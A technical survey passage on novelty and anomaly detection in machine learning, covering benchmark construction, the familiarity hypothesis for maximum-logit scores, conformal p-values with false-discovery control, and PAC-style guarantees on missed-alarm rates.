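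One task says little about which detector to use elsewhere, and the group had been building a much larger test. Emmott and colleagues took 19 public data sets, including satellite measurements, spam and steel faults, and relabelled part of each one as anomalies. From these they made thousands of smaller benchmarks that differed in four respects:

- **Point difficulty:** how closely the anomalies resemble normal points.
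- **Relative frequency:** what share of the data is anomalous. Most published experiments use 1 to 10 percent, while estimates for many security applications are around one in 100,000 or one in a million.
- **Clustering:** whether the anomalies resemble one another. A tight cluster of anomalies creates a dense region of its own, so its members stop looking like outliers. This is called *masking*.
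- **Irrelevant features:** how many of the measurements have nothing to do with the anomalies.

The last of these is a drawback of the group's 2015 recommendation to include as many variables as possible. If each of 10 independent features has a 1 percent chance of an extreme value, a normal point has about a 10 percent chance of at least one. With 100 such features, the chance is 63 percent.

Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015) concluded in an earlier version of the study, *Systematic Construction of Anomaly Detection Benchmarks from Real Data*, that these four properties affect accuracy more than the choice of algorithm does. After the group rebuilt the benchmarks, the isolation forest performed best. The one-class support vector machine and support vector data description, which both draw a boundary around most of the training data, performed worst, and the other algorithms performed almost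 equally well. Newer methods have not clearly displaced the old ones on this kind of data. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) notes that studies often find isolation forests and k-nearest neighbours competitive with far more complex algorithms.

The group also found that detectors need surprisingly little training data. Accuracy rose quickly, levelled off at 500 to 2,000 training points, and then began to fall. The team had a theory for the rapid rise but was still studying the decline at the time of its 2016 report. Masking may cause the decline. If 1 percent of unlabelled training data is anomalous, a sample of 256 contains two or three anomalies, too few to form a cluster, whereas a sample of 10,000 contains about 100. Masking would not explain a decline in a detector that learns only from clean examples of known classes.

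### The familiarity hypothesis

These methods need informative features. Raw pixels are poor ones because two photographs of the same insect may differ at almost every pixel. Researchers therefore apply the methods to a neural network's internal features, usually the numbers z in the last layer before the raw class scores. In his talk, Dietterich reports a test on CIFAR-100, the collection of small photographs, with 80 known classes and 20 novel ones. On the internal features, the isolation forest had an AUROC of 0.51 and the local outlier factor 0.44, no better than guessing. The network's highest probability had an AUROC of 0.67, and its highest raw score, the *maximum logit*, had 0.72.

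Converting raw scores to probabilities removes their overall level, but the maximum logit, which is the highest raw score, keeps it. A low maximum logit can therefore mark a picture as unfamiliar even when one label has a high probability.

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) offers an explanation for why the maximum logit, a crude score, can beat methods designed to find outliers. It proposes that the maximum logit works mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features. Each logit is a weighted sum of features, ℓₖ = Σⱼ wⱼₖ zⱼ. Training produces features that respond to parts of the known classes, and a novel object activates fewer of them, so its logits are lower. A network trained without elephants gives an elephant low logits because its head matches few known features. The trunk and tusks don't affect the logits, because the network has no features for them.

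This would also explain why outlier methods fail. Training moves the known classes away from the centre of the feature space into separate clusters. Novel images activate few features strongly, so most of them stay near the centre, surrounded by the known classes, and an isolation forest needs many cuts to separate them from the rest.

Dietterich and Guyer checked this with a network that knew six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Images from known classes had about 10 features with activations above 1, compared with about 6 for images from the other four classes. In a second experiment, they trained a network on eight kinds of object, including dogs and trains, and held out seven, including cats and cars. They blurred the object in each photograph and left the background sharp, to find the features that depended on the object itself. Of the 857 photographs of held-out objects they examined, the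 one with the lowest maximum logit scored about 7.5 below the average for known objects. Features that normally respond to the object and raise the score were weaker in this photograph, which accounted for 6.2 of the difference. The same type of feature accounted for nearly all the variation in score across the 857 photographs. This is fairly direct evidence, although the detector was weak, with an AUROC of only 0.67 on these images.

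They also tested three predictions. The first was that the maximum logit would beat Mahalanobis distance, which applies one set of weights to every class, including features irrelevant to that class. It did so on all five tests:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNette | ImageNet, easier new classes | ImageNet, harder new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.883 | 0.757 | 0.814 | 0.818 | 0.732 |
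| Highest probability | 0.878 | 0.726 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.718 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.597 | 0.540 | 0.454 | 0.635 | 0.515 |

The second prediction was that hiding part of a known object would make it look novel. Blurring the known objects but not the novel ones lowered AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54. The third was that training on extra classes would help by supplying more informative features. With 10 known and 10 novel classes from CIFAR-100, adding the other 80 classes to the training set raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the score still used only the 10 known labels.

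If the hypothesis is right, these detectors should make certain predictable errors. A known object partly hidden by a tree causes a false alarm. An elephant with wings passes as an ordinary elephant, because it still has all the usual features. A picture that contains both a known and a novel object also passes, because the known object activates its usual features. An automated car might miss the novelty of someone riding a Onewheel for this reason, since the rider still looks like a pedestrian. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the separate objects in an image first and scoring each one, which would help with two objects side by side but not with the winged elephant.

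Networks have been compared with the kittens in a 1970 experiment by Blakemore and Cooper. Kittens raised among only vertical or only horizontal lines were later almost blind to lines in the other direction. A network, too, may be able to detect only the kinds of variation present in its training data.

### Do detectors answer the right question?

More broadly, Li and colleagues argue that a detector should estimate whether an input comes from a different distribution, and that neither distance scores nor probability scores do this. A distance score measures whether the input's features are far from those seen in training, and a probability score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose. Li and colleagues argue that adjusting the formula cannot fix this mismatch.

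In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95 percent accuracy and was then shown dogs. Telling cats from vehicles requires no feature that separates cats from dogs, so the network represented the two animals almost identically. When Mahalanobis distance was used to detect the dogs as unfamiliar, its AUROC was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

Probability scores can also make the opposite error, treating familiar images as unfamiliar because they are hard to label. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is correct and the classifier rightly gives no single label a high probability. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with images from novel classes, AUROC was around 0.6. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, scores based on the network's outputs accepted on average more than 60 percent of unfamiliar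 images when thresholds were set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones.

They found limits to the usual remedies as well:

- **Combining several networks**, or otherwise measuring uncertainty about the model itself, helps less as training data increase. With enough data the possible models all agree, including on inputs that none of them has seen.
- **Training on sample outliers**, so that the network is unsure about them, cost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on altered images of known classes.
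- **Adding an "other" label** works for novelties like the examples behind it. A network learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It then rejected bottles and cans, but often not hamsters and mice.
- **Larger models** improve slowly. Even with features from DINOv2, a large model trained on internet-scale data, a classifier that had seen examples of both familiar and novel images could not fully separate them. Li and colleagues put the remaining error at more than 5 percent, which no score based on those features can remove.

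The criticism is largely convincing about what the scores measure, but it sets a standard that may be impossible to meet. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is novel depends on p(x | novel) / p(x). The numerator describes what novel inputs look like, which nobody knows for an unknown unknown. Li and colleagues recommend methods that at least try to estimate the probability of novelty, but any such method must also assume something about the novelties to come. In practice, designers have to choose between imperfect substitutes based on which novelties are likely.

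Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, responds to Li and colleagues by calling the two findings complementary. Some apparent failures are simply the result of badly built tests. In one benchmark of scanned documents, a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The supposedly novel class was memos, but both the network's training data and the detector's data included memos, so the detector was correct to treat them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained, the same detector reached 0.911. But in 19 tests without this flaw, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of the novelties separated them with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. Detectors without such examples did worse, and none closed the gap. The network often contained the information needed to separate the novelties, but the detectors had no way to identify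 which part of it mattered.

### Distant and close novelties

Results vary greatly with how much a new class resembles the known ones. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for classifiers' tendency to confuse very similar new categories with known ones at high confidence. Balachandran's audit of 24 standard pairs of image collections found only one pair on which the best detector scored below 0.65 while a classifier with labelled examples was nearly perfect. That pair was CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which contain similar small photographs of everyday things.

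However, a network may fail to detect inputs that a person would easily recognize as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues found that scores based on ImageNet classifiers' outputs did about as well as guessing at detecting pictures of striped textures, which no one would mistake for typical ImageNet photographs.

Language models show the same contrast. Balachandran trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to sort messages from internet newsgroups, and scored new messages using the model's internal activations. When the held-out group was about Apple Mac hardware, a topic close to others in the collection, every detector was near guessing, with AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.60. A classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.882. On scanned documents, using a model that reads both text and page layout, plain Mahalanobis distance did much better, with AUROCs of 0.937 for memos, 0.914 for forms, 0.880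 for résumés and 0.862 for scientific papers. Its poor results on Dietterich and Guyer's photographs therefore don't apply everywhere. A more elaborate score, which recorded how the activations changed when parts of the network were switched off at random, did not meaningfully improve on Mahalanobis distance.

Li and colleagues tested BART, another language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Thresholds on its uncertainty scores that accepted 95 percent of familiar examples also accepted more than 92 percent of the examples from each of two other datasets. One of these, SNLI, uses the same three labels as the training data, so a user may want its examples accepted. The other, QNLI, tests whether a sentence answers a question, so accepting its examples is a clearer failure.

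A detector with a high AUROC can still make many errors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) treats the handwritten digits 0 to 5 as known and 6 to 9 as novel, and reports an AUROC of 0.892 and an FPR95 of 44 percent. By the usual convention, this FPR95 means that the detector missed 44 percent of the novel digits when set to wrongly flag 5 percent of the known ones.

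The gap between AUROC and practical performance is wider when novelties are rare. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) addresses the detection of unknown objects in laser scans of roads, where they make up a tiny share of the points. One version had an AUROC of 0.945 but an average precision of only 0.021. Average precision reflects how many of the highest-scoring points are anomalous. If 100 points in a million belong to unknown objects, a detector that finds 95 of them with a 5 percent false-alarm rate also flags about 50,000 ordinary points. The best version had an AUROC of 0.995 and an average precision of 0.742, so a small rise in AUROC corresponded to a very large practical improvement.

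### Choosing a detector with anomalies in hand

Many published scores come from detectors that researchers tuned using anomalies from the same collection as those in the test. The test images are different, which shows that the detector has not memorised individual pictures, but it may still have learned to recognise the collection.

In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) compared how each detector performed when fitted with examples from the collection it would be tested on and when fitted only with examples from other collections. Their baseline was a score that needs no fitting, which compares an input's distance to the nearest class centre with how much its distance varies across all the centres.

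| What the detector fits | ImageNet, same collection | ImageNet, new collection | CIFAR-100, same collection | CIFAR-100, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Weights for 13 summary measures | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Weights for all internal features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On CIFAR-100, the detector that looked best by far did worse on a new collection than the score with no fitting. On ImageNet, fitting still helped, but much less than the usual procedure would suggest. The loss was greatest when the detector had information about which known class an input resembled, since that can identify a collection. The common practice of adjusting a single constant on a separate validation collection did no harm.

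The choice of when to stop training can matter as much. In *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner*, Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026) re-ran three detectors that look for anomalous nodes in networks, such as fraudulent accounts. Published results often come from the training round that scored best on the test itself, which no real user could identify. On a benchmark called Photo, a detector named DEMO ranked first when the round was chosen this way, with an AUROC of 0.888. When they chose the round using only validation data, DEMO's AUROC fell to 0.774 and it ranked last.

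Choosing on the test set gave an advantage of 0.045 to 0.080 on three small benchmarks where the "anomalies" were ordinary classes relabelled as anomalies, but only 0.002 to 0.014 on three benchmarks with real fraud. Hossain and colleagues also found that one component of their detector, which trains on its own confident guesses, added 0.038 to 0.065 on the relabelled benchmarks and gave no benefit on any of the fraud benchmarks.

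## Setting an alarm with a known false-alarm rate

An anomaly score alone is not enough to decide when to raise an alarm. A specimen that an isolation forest scores at 0.67 may be strange or ordinary, depending on how familiar specimens score. In 2017 slides published by the Future of Life Institute, the Oregon team planned to use a conformal test for its screening detector but had not yet found a theoretically justified way to set the threshold. Ranking the scores provides such a way when the goal is to control false alarms.

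### From a score to a p-value

Set aside n familiar specimens that played no part in training the detector, and score each of them. For a new input x with anomaly score s(x), where high means unusual, compute

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as s(x)) / (n + 1),

and raise an alarm if p(x) ≤ a. This resembles the p-value for a label, but it involves no label. It tests only whether x could have come from the same source as the calibration specimens.

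Suppose there are 99 calibration specimens and two of them score 0.67 or more. The new specimen's p-value is then 3/100, which raises an alarm at a = 0.05 but not at a = 0.01. Even a specimen that scored higher than all 99 would get a p-value of 0.01, because with n calibration points the p-value cannot be lower than 1/(n + 1).

False alarms stay at or below a for the same reason that prediction sets reach their coverage. If x is familiar, it is exchangeable with the calibration specimens, and the detector trained on none of them. Ties aside, its score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places, and only the highest a(n + 1) places, rounded down, lead to an alarm. Therefore

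P(alarm | x is familiar) ≤ a(n + 1) / (n + 1) = a.

The proof holds whatever the detector measures. A detector that gave specimens random scores would meet the guarantee at a = 0.05, raising an alarm on 5 percent of familiar inputs and 5 percent of novel ones. A detector that tends to score novel inputs lower than familiar ones would catch even fewer novel inputs. The guarantee therefore allows any missed-alarm rate up to 100 percent, and limiting that rate requires information about the novel inputs.

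A conformal test also has nothing to detect if the new data remain exchangeable with the calibration set, as *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) points out. This may be the case with the pedestrians who jump clear of the car.

### When novelty is rare

A false-alarm rate of 1 percent sounds low, but its practical meaning depends on how rare novel inputs are. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is novel and the detector catches 90 percent of them. Among 100,000 inputs there are 100 novel ones, which produce 90 alarms. The other 99,900 produce 999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8 percent, are real. If π is the fraction of novel inputs and d is the fraction of them that the detector catches, then

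share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a).

In the stream survey, where 300 of 1,000 objects in a net might be novel, the same detector would raise 270 real alarms and 7 false ones, so 97 percent of its alarms would be real.

The people who check the alarms will care more about this share than about the false-alarm rate. To make nine in ten alarms real when 1 input in 1,000 is novel, a would have to fall to about 0.0001. At that level, no alarm is possible without roughly 10,000 calibration examples, and the detector would still have to catch 90 percent of novel inputs at the much stricter threshold, which would be difficult. Users also rarely know π, so they can't work out the right a beforehand.

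### Many inputs, one calibration set

The 1995 *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* sets the threshold from the p-values. It is designed to limit the *false discovery rate*, the average share of alarms that are false, counting the share as zero when there are no alarms. Given m inputs and a target rate a, the procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most ak/m, and raises an alarm on the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

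With ten specimens and a = 0.1, the limits ak/m are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and so on. Suppose four specimens have p-values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.04, and the rest are above 0.1. The largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is within its limit is 4, so those four specimens raise alarms. The second p-value exceeds its limit of 0.02, but it still leads to an alarm because the fourth is within its limit. The reasoning is that a cutoff of 0.04 on ten specimens should produce at most 0.4 false alarms on average, which is a tenth of the four alarms raised.

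That reasoning is loose, because the cutoff depends on the same p-values. Benjamini and Hochberg proved the result for independent p-values, and conformal p-values are not independent. The program ranks every new specimen against the same calibration scores, so if those happen to be low, the new p-values all tend to be small. Bates, Candès and colleagues worked out the consequences in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021). The correlation between the p-values of two familiar inputs is exactly 1/(n + 2) when the scores have no ties.

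With 1,000 calibration points, the correlation between any two p-values is only about 0.001, but these correlations add up in *Fisher's combination test*, which sums −2 log p over a batch to decide whether the batch contains anything novel. A batch of 3,000 inputs has about 4.5 million pairs, and together their correlations make the variance of the sum four times as large as the test assumes. Bates and colleagues proved that in large samples with three test inputs per calibration point, a Fisher test with a nominal error rate of 5 percent raises a false alarm 20.5 percent of the time. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is above 71 percent.

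The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works because, roughly, when one familiar input has a higher p-value, the others tend to have higher p-values too. Benjamini and Yekutieli had shown in 2001 that this condition, called *positive regression dependence*, is enough for the procedure to work. Bates and colleagues proved that conformal p-values satisfy it if the scores are continuous and the familiar inputs are independent of one another and of the calibration data. The false discovery rate is then at most (1 − π)a. They also showed that the guarantee still holds with *Storey's correction*, which estimates 1 − π from the data and relaxes the cutoff accordingly.

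The lower limit on p-values is a problem here too. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, note that the procedure raises either no alarms or at least m / (a(n + 1)) of them. With 1,000 inputs, 999 calibration points and a = 0.1, the minimum is ten. If only one of the 1,000 inputs is novel, it can't trigger an alarm unless at least nine familiar inputs also do. Raising a single alarm would require at least 9,999 calibration points.

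### A guarantee for the calibration set in hand

Like coverage, these guarantees are averages over all the calibration sets one might have drawn. A laboratory with a single collection of 999 specimens would rather know the false-alarm rate for that collection. That rate varies between collections, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points for a = 0.01. The relative spread shrinks in proportion to 1/√(na), so stricter thresholds need more data.

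Bates and colleagues correct for this by raising the p-values. For each calibration score, some fraction of all familiar inputs score at least as high. These n fractions are unknown without the exact distribution of familiar scores, but they behave like random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The ith smallest fraction is the true false-alarm rate of a rule that raises an alarm whenever p(x) ≤ i/(n + 1). The method therefore finds limits b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the ith smallest fraction is at most bᵢ for every i. It then replaces the p-value i/(n + 1) with bᵢ.

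With 1,000 calibration points and δ = 0.1, one version of the method raises the smallest p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046, and a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. A cruder textbook bound adds the same amount to every p-value, which would raise the smallest to about 0.04 and make most alarms impossible. For at least 90 percent of calibration sets, the adjusted p-values are valid at every threshold at once. They are also independent of one another once the calibration set is fixed, so even Fisher's test is safe to use.

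Bates and colleagues compared ordinary and adjusted p-values on seven public data sets, with an isolation forest as the detector and at most 2,000 calibration points. One in ten test inputs was an outlier. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with Storey's correction, with a target of 20 percent of alarms being false. The "unlucky" columns in the table give the 90th percentile across calibration sets. All figures are percentages.

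| Data set | False share, ordinary, average | False share, ordinary, unlucky | False share, adjusted, unlucky | Outliers found, ordinary | Outliers found, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 19.6 | 22.8 | 19.8 | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| KDDCup99 | 19.4 | 23.0 | 16.8 | 75.4 | 68.4 |
| Credit card | 19.1 | 22.8 | 20.2 | 67.9 | 61.1 |
| Digits | 20.2 | 26.6 | 17.3 | 41.7 | 9.6 |
| Mammography | 18.7 | 28.6 | 17.0 | 17.6 | 5.9 |
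| Cover | 9.9 | 29.7 | 14.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| ALOI | 2.5 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Ordinary p-values met the target on average, except for a negligible excess on Digits, but on six of the seven data sets an unlucky user would have exceeded it. The adjustment fixed this on almost every data set. It removed almost no detections on Shuttle but more than three quarters of them on Digits. The share of outliers found ranged from 0 to 98 percent, although the same guarantee applied throughout.

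Detecting that a batch contains outliers is easier than identifying which items they are. Bates and colleagues tested batches of Digits data using Fisher's method and a stricter 10 percent target. With adjusted p-values, the test still detected 81 percent of the batches with outliers, compared with 97 percent with ordinary p-values.

Even for a fixed calibration set, the false discovery rate is an average over future collections of inputs, and the share of false alarms in today's collection may be much higher. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) bounds that share directly. The ranks of familiar inputs among calibration scores have the same joint distribution whatever the data or the detector, so a computer can simulate the ranks many times and draw a curve that the number of familiar inputs below each threshold will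 rarely exceed. Dividing the curve's value at a threshold by the number of alarms at that threshold gives an upper limit on the share of false alarms.

The limit holds at all thresholds at once, so an analyst can choose one after seeing the results. With the ordinary procedure, raising the threshold a because it produced too few alarms invalidates the guarantee. In simulations with 1,000 calibration points and 1,000 inputs, the limit held at every threshold in 96 of 100 runs; the target was 90. Song and colleagues assume exchangeable scores without ties, and they acknowledge that the limit can be loose at any single threshold.

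### Scarce and contaminated calibration data

Checking that examples are familiar takes effort, so much recent research tries to get more out of fewer checked examples. Deng and Fu study a simple method that fills the gaps between possible p-values with random numbers. If A calibration scores exceed the new one and there are no ties, the p-value becomes (A + U)/(n + 1), where U is a random number between 0 and 1, so it can be arbitrarily small. They proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee still holds if the calibration scores and familiar test scores are jointly exchangeable, given the scores of the novel inputs.

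In one simulation with 50 calibration points and a = 0.05, this raised the detection rate from 37 to 42 percent. Perfect knowledge of the familiar distribution would have given 44 percent. With 500 points, it made almost no difference. Random numbers contain no information about the inputs, and trying to add some by giving the smallest random numbers to the highest scores fails badly. In simulations with 19 calibration points and 1,000 inputs, this produced false discovery rates of 31 and 36 percent against a target of 5 percent.

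Another option is to use all the familiar data for both training and calibration. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes software that does this by repeatedly leaving some examples out of training. This gives finer p-values, but it takes more computation and the guarantee is only approximate. *Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2025) describes a method that keeps the guarantee exact. It trains the detector on the reference data and the new inputs together, and the result does not depend on the order of the reference examples and the input under test, so a familiar input remains exchangeable with the reference data.

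In the most flexible version, each new input gets its own detector, and the p-values may not be positively dependent. Lee and colleagues found a case in which the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then exceeded its target. They replace p-values with *e-values*, non-negative numbers that average at most 1 for a familiar input, so a large one is evidence of novelty. A version of the procedure for e-values works under any form of dependence. It takes more computation, since the program may have to train at least one model for every input it tests. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) uses a different kind of p-value, for which positive dependence also fails, and restores the guarantee with a special procedure.

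All of these methods assume that the calibration set contains only familiar examples, but it may include a few novel ones, such as an unrecognised species among the reference stoneflies. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, show that this usually makes the test too cautious. Suppose 30 of 1,000 calibration specimens are novel and have the 30 highest scores. At a = 0.02, a new specimen raises an alarm only if at most 19 calibration scores are as high as its own, so it must outscore at least 11 of the 30 novel specimens. This makes both false alarms and detections rarer. The false-alarm guarantee can fail only if the novel specimens in the calibration set tend to score low, for instance because the detector is poor or an adversary chose them.

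Deleting the highest-scoring calibration examples is a poor remedy for contamination because some of them are familiar. Bashari and colleagues tested it on six image collections with 3 percent contamination and a = 0.01, and the false-alarm rate rose to 2.7 percent. In their method, a person labels the 50 highest-scoring examples and only the outliers are removed. This kept false alarms at 1 percent and detected about 1.5 times as many outliers as calibrating on the contaminated set, almost as many as calibrating on a clean one. They prove that the method is approximately valid when the number of labels is at most a(n + 1) and the calibration set contains many familiar examples. Labeling 50 randomly chosen examples instead, and calibrating only on the clean ones, detected no outliers because the smallest possible p-value was about 0.02, which is above a.

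Cleaning does not help if familiar inputs have changed since calibration. Lee and colleagues describe a filter for malicious prompts to a language model. Its reference set consists of harmless prompts from a sample of people, but other users' harmless prompts may look different, which can push false alarms above the target. To correct for this, Lee and colleagues weight each reference example by how much more common such inputs are in use than in the reference set. The guarantee holds only if these ratios are known. *ConfHIT* (Laghuvarapu, Jin and Sun, 2026) uses similar weights to test whether a batch contains at least one outlier. When the ratios are unknown, it estimates them from data, and its error rate then depends on how accurate the estimates are.

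## Setting an alarm with a known missed-alarm rate

A conformal test limits the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed alarms, which usually matter more for safety. If an automated car flags an ordinary cyclist as unfamiliar, it slows down unnecessarily. If it accepts a Onewheel rider as a pedestrian, it may misjudge the rider's speed and cause a collision. In the stream survey, a false alarm takes up some of a specialist's time, while a missed alarm makes the species counts wrong.

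Limiting missed alarms is easy with labelled examples of whatever the alarm should detect. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) covers an alarm for fires in camera images. Suppose the designers have scores for 99 fire images kept out of training, and the alarm sounds for any score at or above the fifth lowest. It then misses a new fire only if that fire's score is among the five lowest of 100, which has a probability of 5 percent. This applies the same conformal ranking argument to fires instead of familiar inputs.

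A novel class has no labelled images. Labelled images of twigs would give a threshold for twigs, but they would not show how often the detector misses worms or an undescribed mayfly.

### Subtracting the familiar inputs

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli, Dietterich, Fern et al., 2018) gives a method for estimating the missed-alarm rate without labelled novel examples. The method needs two samples. The *clean* sample contains only known classes. The *mixture* is an unlabelled sample from the place of use, such as everything in a net, and a fraction π of it is novel.

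For a threshold t, let F₀ be the fraction of familiar inputs with anomaly scores at or below t, and let F_a and F_m be the same fractions for novel inputs and for the mixture. Inputs at or below the threshold raise no alarm, so F_a is the missed-alarm rate and 1 − F₀ is the false-alarm rate. The mixture consists of familiar and novel inputs, so

F_m = (1 − π)F₀ + πF_a,

and therefore

F_a = (F_m − (1 − π)F₀) / π.

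Both samples can be scored, which gives F₀ and F_m, and if π is known the formula gives F_a.

Suppose π = 0.1, and at some threshold F_m = 0.86 and F₀ = 0.95. Then F_a = (0.86 − 0.9 × 0.95) / 0.1 = 0.05. In a sample of 1,000 objects, 140 raise an alarm. About 900 objects are familiar, and 5 percent of those, or 45, should raise false alarms. The other 95 alarms must come from the 100 novel objects, so the detector misses five of them, or 5 percent.

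The full procedure is:

1. Train an anomaly detector on the clean sample, and score both samples.
2. At every score that occurs, measure F₀ and F_m and calculate F_a.
3. Choose the highest threshold at which the calculated F_a is no more than q, the target missed-alarm rate.

The highest such threshold gives the fewest false alarms. Liu and colleagues used an isolation forest as the detector and scored each clean example only with trees built without it, so they needed no separate calibration set.

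Suppose the user wrongly believes that π is 0.2. At the same threshold, the formula gives (0.86 − 0.8 × 0.95) / 0.2 = 0.5. The program estimates that it misses half of the novel objects, so it lowers the threshold. This is safe, because a lower threshold can only catch more novel objects, but it causes many false alarms. Half of the group that the program treats as novel is actually familiar, so to catch 95 percent of that group, it must raise alarms on at least 90 percent of familiar inputs.

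Understating π is dangerous. With π set to 0.09, the formula gives about −0.05, an impossible value that the program treats as low enough to raise the threshold further.

An overestimate is safe only if F₀ is at least as large as F_m at every threshold, which means that novel inputs must not tend to score lower than familiar ones. Liu and colleagues call this condition *admissibility* and expect most reasonable detectors to satisfy it. However, Mahalanobis distance did worse than guessing in one of Dietterich and Guyer's tests, which is possible only if the condition fails.

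### How much data the guarantee needs

Dividing by π magnifies the sampling errors in the measured fractions. If F_m and F₀ are each wrong by one percentage point, F_a can be wrong by (2 − π)/π points. That is 3 points when π is 0.5, 19 when it is 0.1 and 199 when it is 0.01.

Liu and colleagues proved how large the samples must be to keep this error below a chosen slack, ε. If each sample has n independent points, scores are continuous, and

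n > ½ ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − π)/π)²,

then with probability at least 1 − δ the true missed-alarm rate is at most q + ε. Guarantees of this form are called *probably approximately correct*, or PAC: δ covers the "probably" and ε the "approximately".

The proof uses an inequality that Massart published in 1990. For a sample of n independent points, it limits the largest gap, over all thresholds, between a measured fraction and the true one:

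P(largest gap > h) ≤ 2 exp(−2nh²).

Let h = επ/(2 − π). The sample size in the theorem makes the right-hand side smaller than 1 − √(1 − δ), so each sample keeps its gap within h with probability at least √(1 − δ). The two samples are independent, so both do so with probability at least 1 − δ. The error in F_a is then at most

h/π + (1 − π)h/π = (2 − π)h/π = ε.

The program chose a threshold where its estimate of F_a was at most q, so the true value is at most q + ε. Massart's inequality holds for all thresholds at once, so the program can choose its threshold from the same data.

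With δ = ε = 0.05, the theorem requires about 7,900 points per sample when π is 0.5, about 315,000 when π is 0.1 and about 35 million when π is 0.01.

A few labels could replace most of these data. Suppose specialists examine random specimens until they find 29 novel ones, which takes about 290 specimens when π is 0.1. If they set the threshold at the lowest of the 29 scores, the probability that the missed-alarm rate exceeds 10 percent is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 percent. With q = 0.05, the theorem gives the same assurance when each sample contains 315,000 unlabelled points. So the unlabelled method makes most sense where data are plentiful and expert labels are slow, expensive or unreliable.

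It also helps to collect the mixture where novel inputs are common. The threshold depends on what novel inputs look like, not on how common they are, so it remains valid where they are rarer. An ecologist could collect the mixture from a stream where unlisted species are known to be common, provided the same unlisted species occur elsewhere in the same proportions to one another.

If the total number of points is fixed, the best split depends on π. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022) derived it in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, a longer version of the work. If the two samples share the allowed chance of failure equally, the mixture should be (1 − π)^(−2/3) times as large as the clean sample. The mixture then gets about 52 percent of the points when π is 0.1 and 61 percent when it is 0.5, so an equal split is almost ideal when novelties are rare.

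### Detection rates and false alarms in tests

The 2018 paper first tested the method on artificial data with nine features. For familiar points, every feature followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each novel point, three or four features chosen at random had a mean of 3 instead. The target was to detect 95 percent of novel points, and the table gives the average percentage detected over 100 runs.

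| Novel fraction, π | 100 points per sample | 1,000 points | 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 71.0 | 88.4 | 91.8 |
| 0.05 | 82.6 | 92.3 | 94.5 |
| 0.10 | 90.6 | 93.4 | 95.1 |
| 0.20 | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| 0.50 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 95.0 |

The worst result is unsurprising because a mixture of 100 points with π = 0.01 contains one novel point on average. The rule for choosing a threshold probably adds to the shortfall. It picks the highest threshold at which the estimate of F_a falls below q, but the estimate fluctuates and is often too low there by chance. Liu and colleagues tried smoothing the estimate so that it could only rise with the threshold. With 1,000 points and π = 0.1, this increased detection to 96.9 percent but also increased false alarms from 1.7 to 31.3 percent.

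The theorem's guarantee is also much more conservative than these results. With 10,000 points per sample and π = 0.1, 95 of the 100 runs reached a detection rate that the theorem guarantees only with about 860,000 points.

For more realistic tests, Liu and colleagues took public data sets from the UCI repository and treated some classes as familiar and the rest as novel. In the 2018 paper, false-alarm rates on these data ranged from 3.6 to 26.9 percent. The 2022 paper repeated the tests with different sample sizes, and the range widened to 0.06–85.05 percent. The table shows the 2022 results for a 95 percent detection target and π = 0.1, first with the correct π and then with π overstated as 0.108. It includes two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs). All figures are percentages.

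| Data set | Detected, correct π | False alarms, correct π | Detected, π overstated | False alarms, π overstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 95.2 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 17.4 |
| Page blocks | 90.5 | 18.8 | 93.9 | 25.4 |
| Optical digits | 90.8 | 23.1 | 94.2 | 29.6 |
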